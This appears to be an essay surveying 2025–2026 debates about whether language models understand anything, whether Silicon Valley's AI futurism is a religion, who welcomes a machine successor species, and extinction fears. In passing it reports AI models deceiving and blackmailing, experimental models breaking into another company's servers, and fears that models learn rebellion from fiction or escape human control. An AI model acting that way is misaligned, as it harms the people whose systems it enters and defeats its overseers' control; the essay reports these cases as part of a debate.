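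Harper took up that subject in his *Atlantic* essay of June 2025, which starts with the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's warning that machines were gaining ground on humanity. He then objects to Altman's boast about a model's "emotional intelligence", Amodei's prediction of AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", and Hassabis's hope for models that understand the world. In the extracts on Slashdot, he replies that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Drawing on *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, he says that readers imagine a mind behind the text these models produce by guessing words. He adds that calling AI a con doesn't mean it is useless or will not transform the world, a qualification that Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* also quotes.

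The journalist Kelsey Piper answered him in 2026 in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Her first objection is that predicting text is only the first stage of a model's training, and she thinks almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Piper installed GPT-2, an old model that had only been through this stage, and asked it who was president in 1880. Instead of answering, it continued the sentence with invented political history. After this stage, developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they earn a high score for accuracy or for pleasing the user.

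One of Piper's readers replied that every language model still predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right that a finished chatbot produces its answers one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But after the first stage of training, those probabilities estimate what a human writer would have put next, whereas after reinforcement learning they favour whatever tends to earn a good score. Harper's description leaves out this change. Piper's demonstration is still less conclusive than it looks, because GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models and some of the difference must come from size.

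Piper's other objection is about what the models do. She asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to find and install GPT-2, which took less than five minutes. Meanwhile, another copy of Claude was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error, worked out the cause and fixed it while she worked. Readers of The Argument were less impressed. One had spent so long tracking down subtle bugs in Claude's code that using it saved no time, and another noted that Anthropic was still advertising more than 100 engineering jobs. The blogger benthams makes a case like Piper's against Bender and Hanna in *"The AI Con" Con*, writing that AI can automate large parts of coding and finish in moments tasks that take people hours.

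By late 2026 the evidence supported Piper much more strongly than before. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with Harper's statement that the models only "mimic and mirror". The models remain uneven at longer practical tasks. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

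None of this proves that a model understands anything. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a version in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step, and the steps are valid whether or not the system that found them understood them. Danger doesn't require understanding either, since a virus understands nothing and can kill millions of people. So Harper could be right about the inner life of language models, and that would tell us very little about whether they can take people's jobs, break into computers or escape human control. Those risks depend on what the systems can do and what they tend to do. Earlier hype faded, but that is poor evidence about machines that can do so much more. Great ability doesn't show that AI will turn on people, and someone could accept every result from 2026 and still think Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent absurd.

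Understanding matters more for the uses of AI that trouble Harper in the 2025 essay, such as chatbot therapists and the AI friends that Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta to provide. A mathematician can use a proof from a machine with no mind, but a lonely person who confides in a chatbot may care very much whether it has one.

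## Does Harper treat Silicon Valley's view of the future as a religion?

Harper mostly doesn't treat it as a religion. He compares technologists' view of the future to science fiction, and when he writes about religion, in 2026, he wants its help against the technologists. Other critics do call these beliefs a religion or a cult, and it is easy to attribute their argument to him by mistake.

### Paradise or enslavement by machines

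In the Vox interview, also released as the podcast episode *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024), Harper complained that the "science fiction ideology" allows only two futures, one in which AI brings paradise and one in which machines enslave humanity. It leaves no room for duller outcomes, such as a world where AI makes some people rich, puts others out of work and changes little else.

On another podcast in December 2023, Harper discussed the books that technology leaders read. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman have all said they like the novelist Iain M. Banks. Banks's Culture novels describe a society without scarcity, where hugely intelligent machines run almost everything and people do as they please. This is the paradise in Harper's pair of paradise and enslavement,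 though some readers may see it as a comfortable form of enslavement. But liking these novels is weak evidence of what someone expects to happen. Banks wrote from the left, and Boucher and McAvan describe these billionaires as right-wing libertarians, so they evidently don't adopt all the ideas in the books they like.

Harper's two futures partly resemble millenarian belief, since each would completely transform the world and many people in the AI industry expect one of them soon. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

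The match is weaker on how the story ends. Millenarians often expect, with certainty, that catastrophe will lead to paradise. In Silicon Valley's version, catastrophe and paradise are alternatives, the outcome depends on engineering and politics, and someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. The comparison with millenarianism is also a reader's inference. Harper himself makes a comparison with science fiction, and people can take a silly forecast from a novel without holding it as a religious belief.

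Brennan, the rationalist who criticised the TESCREAL label, has given an insider's description much like Harper's. In an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Brennan said that many AI safety advocates expect AI to be able either to kill everyone or to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy, where people would live as immortals without material scarcity. Brennan was contrasting this view with that of Andreessen, one of the best-known AI optimists, who by Brennan's account expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did.

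### Sin and the successor species

Harper opens his June 2026 essay in The Atlantic with embarrassment at calling something a sin, which feels to him like throwing salt over his shoulder. But he can find no other word strong enough for companies that market digital girlfriends to heartsick young people and robot companions to lonely old ones, or for a billionaire who plans to sell intelligence as a utility, like water, after training it on "humanity's stolen intellectual property".

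Harper approves of secular critics who concentrate on measurable harms, because governments can write rules about those. But he asks readers to imagine that all these harms magically disappeared, so that AI no longer damaged the environment, led to the mistreatment of workers, or served war and surveillance. He thinks something would still be wrong, because AI would unsettle traditional ideas of human dignity and threaten to hand the most interesting parts of life and work to machines.

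Harper argues that a critic can't explain what would be wrong without an account of what a human being is. He finds one in Christian writers. The Presbyterian theologian Carl Trueman asks in *The Desecration of Man* whether the word "dehumanized" can mean anything if human nature is an empty abstraction. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, describes people who own more and more while living less and less like human beings.

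Harper thinks many secular critics are stuck with what the literary scholar Leif Weatherby calls "remainder humanism", which defines the human as whatever machines can't yet do. Someone who thought chess made people special had to turn to conversation instead, and then perhaps to mathematics, which AI can now do too. The Christian doctrine of the *Imago Dei*, that God made humans in his image, avoids this problem by basing human worth on where people come from. "ChatGPT was not made in the image of God," Harper writes, however impressive the imitation becomes.

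Harper asks readers to accept that humans have a universal nature or essence that needs protecting from technology. He calls himself "a not especially observant Presbyterian" and doesn't ask anyone to convert.

Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, says that one of the central aims of the same encyclical is to counter the "secular apocalypses" of AI culture. Harper cites the encyclical for its view of human nature, without mentioning apocalypse.

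### Can this persuade people who don't share the faith?

Secular humanists sometimes abandon the position Harper wants them to defend. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, reviewed a book by the critic Adam Kirsch on two movements that welcome the end of human life as we know it. According to the reviewer, Kirsch ends by suggesting that even a true humanism might have to accept, with sorrow, a world without humans. The reviewer recommends considering what Christianity offers before accepting that conclusion.

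But an unbeliever may agree that the *Imago Dei* would protect human dignity if God existed, and still have no reason to think that God exists. Harper's weaker premise, that humans have some essence, is easier to accept but protects dignity less. If that essence consists of abilities such as reasoning or language, machines can match them, and its defenders must again look for something else that sets humans apart. Unbelievers can't appeal to an essence that consists of having been made by God.

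They have other options. A newborn baby can do far less than a chatbot, and hardly anyone concludes that it matters less. A secular explanation is that the baby can suffer and be happy and has a life ahead of it, none of which depends on outperforming a machine. A Christian might reply that modern respect for babies is itself inherited from Christianity. Perhaps it is, but an idea's origin, whether Christian or eugenic, doesn't settle whether the idea is right. The secular explanation also implies that a machine that could suffer would matter, which Harper might dislike.

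The Hinternet's *Computer World* applies Weatherby's phrase to the humanities. It is by a philosopher who converted to Christianity but writes largely for readers who don't believe in the supernatural. The philosopher thinks scholars who defend their subjects as a way of producing research results will lose, because machines can increasingly produce those results. The better defences are ethical self-cultivation, civic belonging and the discovery of meaning in a tradition, all of which an atheist can accept. Someone who learns Greek to read Homer, for example, gains something that no machine can gain for them.

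This also addresses Harper's worry about handing over the interesting parts of life, and does so more directly than the *Imago Dei* does. If what machines can do is "in some sense irrelevant" to human worth, as he says, he needs a separate reason to mind when they take over the interesting work. The natural reason, which doesn't depend on theology, is that doing such work is part of a good life.

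Faith doesn't reliably keep people from remainder humanism either. In the Theopolis Institute's *Becoming What We Make*, a Christian writer complains that fellow believers have often coped with AI by insisting that any ability that threatens human uniqueness must be demonic.

Harper's premise also has a difficulty because Silicon Valley has its own positive account of humanity. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the Church's respect for finite people with a "Promethean humanism" that values striving and ingenuity. Someone who holds the Promethean view can agree with Harper that humans have an essence and say that building something greater than ourselves would fulfil it.

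### Who wants a successor?

Harper doesn't name the leaders he accuses of trying to create a successor species, but such people exist. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes the Google co-founder Larry Page calling superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". An early website for effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development, said that its supporters had "no affinity for biological humans".

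In an interview that Qureshi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a man who thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving than people and worried that the "monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge in future. Sun, who has spent a long time among AI researchers, didn't think this belief was common in the labs. Altman's position is harder to classify, because he has said that humans will be the first species "to design our own descendants" but has also talked of people merging with machines.

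Yudkowsky and the rationalists who share his fears want to prevent what Page and Sutton welcome. Page reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist". On this question the rationalists agree with Harper, so his accusation doesn't apply to them.

Torres disagrees, arguing that transhumanists such as Yudkowsky also favour extinction, because the posthumans they hope for would replace us. Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Brennan also thinks that a digital upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan. If an upload is the same person, humanity could move into computers without anybody dying, but if it is only a copy, the move could kill everyone. Harper doesn't discuss uploading in the June essay, though his wish to protect human nature from technology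 suggests that he would object to it. His criticism therefore applies to rationalists who hope to become something other than human, but not to those who just want people to survive.

Harper's January 2024 charge of panic, by contrast, applies to people who fear AI but not to those who welcome a successor. Only his criticism about science fiction applies to both groups.

### The critics who do call it a religion

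In the May 2026 Religion News Service article, Torres explicitly calls the TESCREAL bundle a "secular religion" and describes the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as a "clash of eschatologies". Torres says its followers expect immortality, an end to suffering and a paradise in the literal heavens. The singularity, when AI overtakes human intelligence, reminds Torres of the Rapture, and Torres sees freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them as a kind of resurrection. After leaving evangelical Christianity, Torres found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". This experience is good evidence about one convert, but weaker evidence about engineers who never had a faith to replace.

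Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and the author of *Tech Agnostic*, told the same reporter that these ideas form a more influential religion than most of the world's actual religions. He compares the factions to denominations. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) quotes his earlier remark that, given the billions at stake, it would not take much more to make the rationalists a cult. Epstein complains that cultish religions get people to ignore common sense about present problems.

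People in the industry also use the word "cult" against one another. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and police arrested a suspect who had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Andreessen said that those who preach for "an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that only law could prevent extinction. Torres would put Andreessen and Yudkowsky in the same religion, but Andreessen made much the same accusation only against his opponents, to discredit them.

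The accusation came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, whereas a very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" as the public discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. Lichtenberg points out that a belief can spread through repetition, whether it is true or false. He thinks public anger about data centres had also made the audience more receptive.

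Several writers responded to the alarm by examining the rationalists. *Will AI lead us to extinction?* (2026), a New York Times opinion piece by a Georgetown computer scientist that the Catalan newspaper *Ara* carried, traces how Yudkowsky's ideas reached the AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly ran a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's work. The professor concludes that Altman's or Amodei's dark talk about the future needn't mean they have found frightening evidence, because rationalists always talk like that.

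This is a sensible reason to discount what they say. If people would give the same warning whatever the evidence, we learn nothing from the warning itself. But there is other evidence, including an incident the professor also mentions, in which experimental OpenAI models broke into another company's servers in July 2026. The professor offers Jensen Huang of Nvidia as a calmer executive with few rationalist connections, but Huang also has an interest in the matter, because he sells chips to the AI companies.

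Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, wrote that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist subculture. He called the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and said the number of AI doomers who hold them gave him pause. But he added that AI wouldn't be safe just because these ideas are absurd. On the same day, Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attacked an "AI cult" that hopes posthumans will be a "worthy successor" to our species. This comes closest to Harper's June essay, but Maréchal goes much further, calling the worldview "technofascism" and accusing its billionaire believers of wanting to replace democracy.

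### Does the resemblance matter?

The main objection to calling this view a religion is that an uncertain argument about probabilities is different from a leap of faith. The rationalist blogger ZMD (2025) made this objection to the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Metz had written in August 2025 about Silicon Valley's "techno-religion", and had said in an audio commentary that the case for powerful AI arriving soon was "based on faith". ZMD cited measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, which showed that the length of task the models could complete was doubling every seven months. ZMD also cited Hinton as someone who clearly didn't get his view from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and whose own impression is that the existential threat is above 50 per cent.

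Metz answered that trends can slow or stop, that the same group had found AI slowing programmers down, and that many of Hinton's former students disagree with him. These are fair points, but they are objections to evidence, and a leap of faith doesn't rest on evidence. Achievements in coding and mathematics in 2026 also suggest that the trend has not stopped yet.

One reader of the interview defended the religious wording, suggesting that rationalists tend to hear "near-religious" as "without evidence", while many other people would take it to mean that a concern is about ultimate things, makes heavy moral demands and binds a community together. In that sense the description fits the rationalists fairly well and isn't an insult. A participant in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* thinks "techno-religion" suits the futurist Ray Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky,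 and that Yudkowsky had more influence because people trained in science found his reasoning credible.

Torres's parallels with religion may explain why some people find predictions about AI attractive, which is a reason to examine those predictions more carefully, but they can't show that the predictions are false. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in ten years, they too would predict a catastrophe, demand sacrifices and probably spend a lot of time with one another. They would look rather like an apocalyptic sect, and we would have to check their measurements to tell the difference. It also matters whether believers change their minds. Yudkowsky's turn against building superhuman AI is some evidence that argument can move him, although Torres might say he had only moved to another branch of the same religion.

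Amodei, whom SFist lists among the rationalists, agrees with part of the religious criticism. He warns against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction. He also calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, which is close to what Harper wrote in 2024. Yet he thinks the world was much closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. He argues that the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and bases his own concern on the deception, blackmail and other strange behaviour that AI models have already shown.

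As the head of an AI company, Amodei has a commercial reason to sound moderate. He doesn't entirely follow his own advice about language, since his essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He also gives science fiction a more literal role than Harper does. Developers train AI models on many stories about machines that rebel, and Amodei fears that the models could learn to rebel from them.
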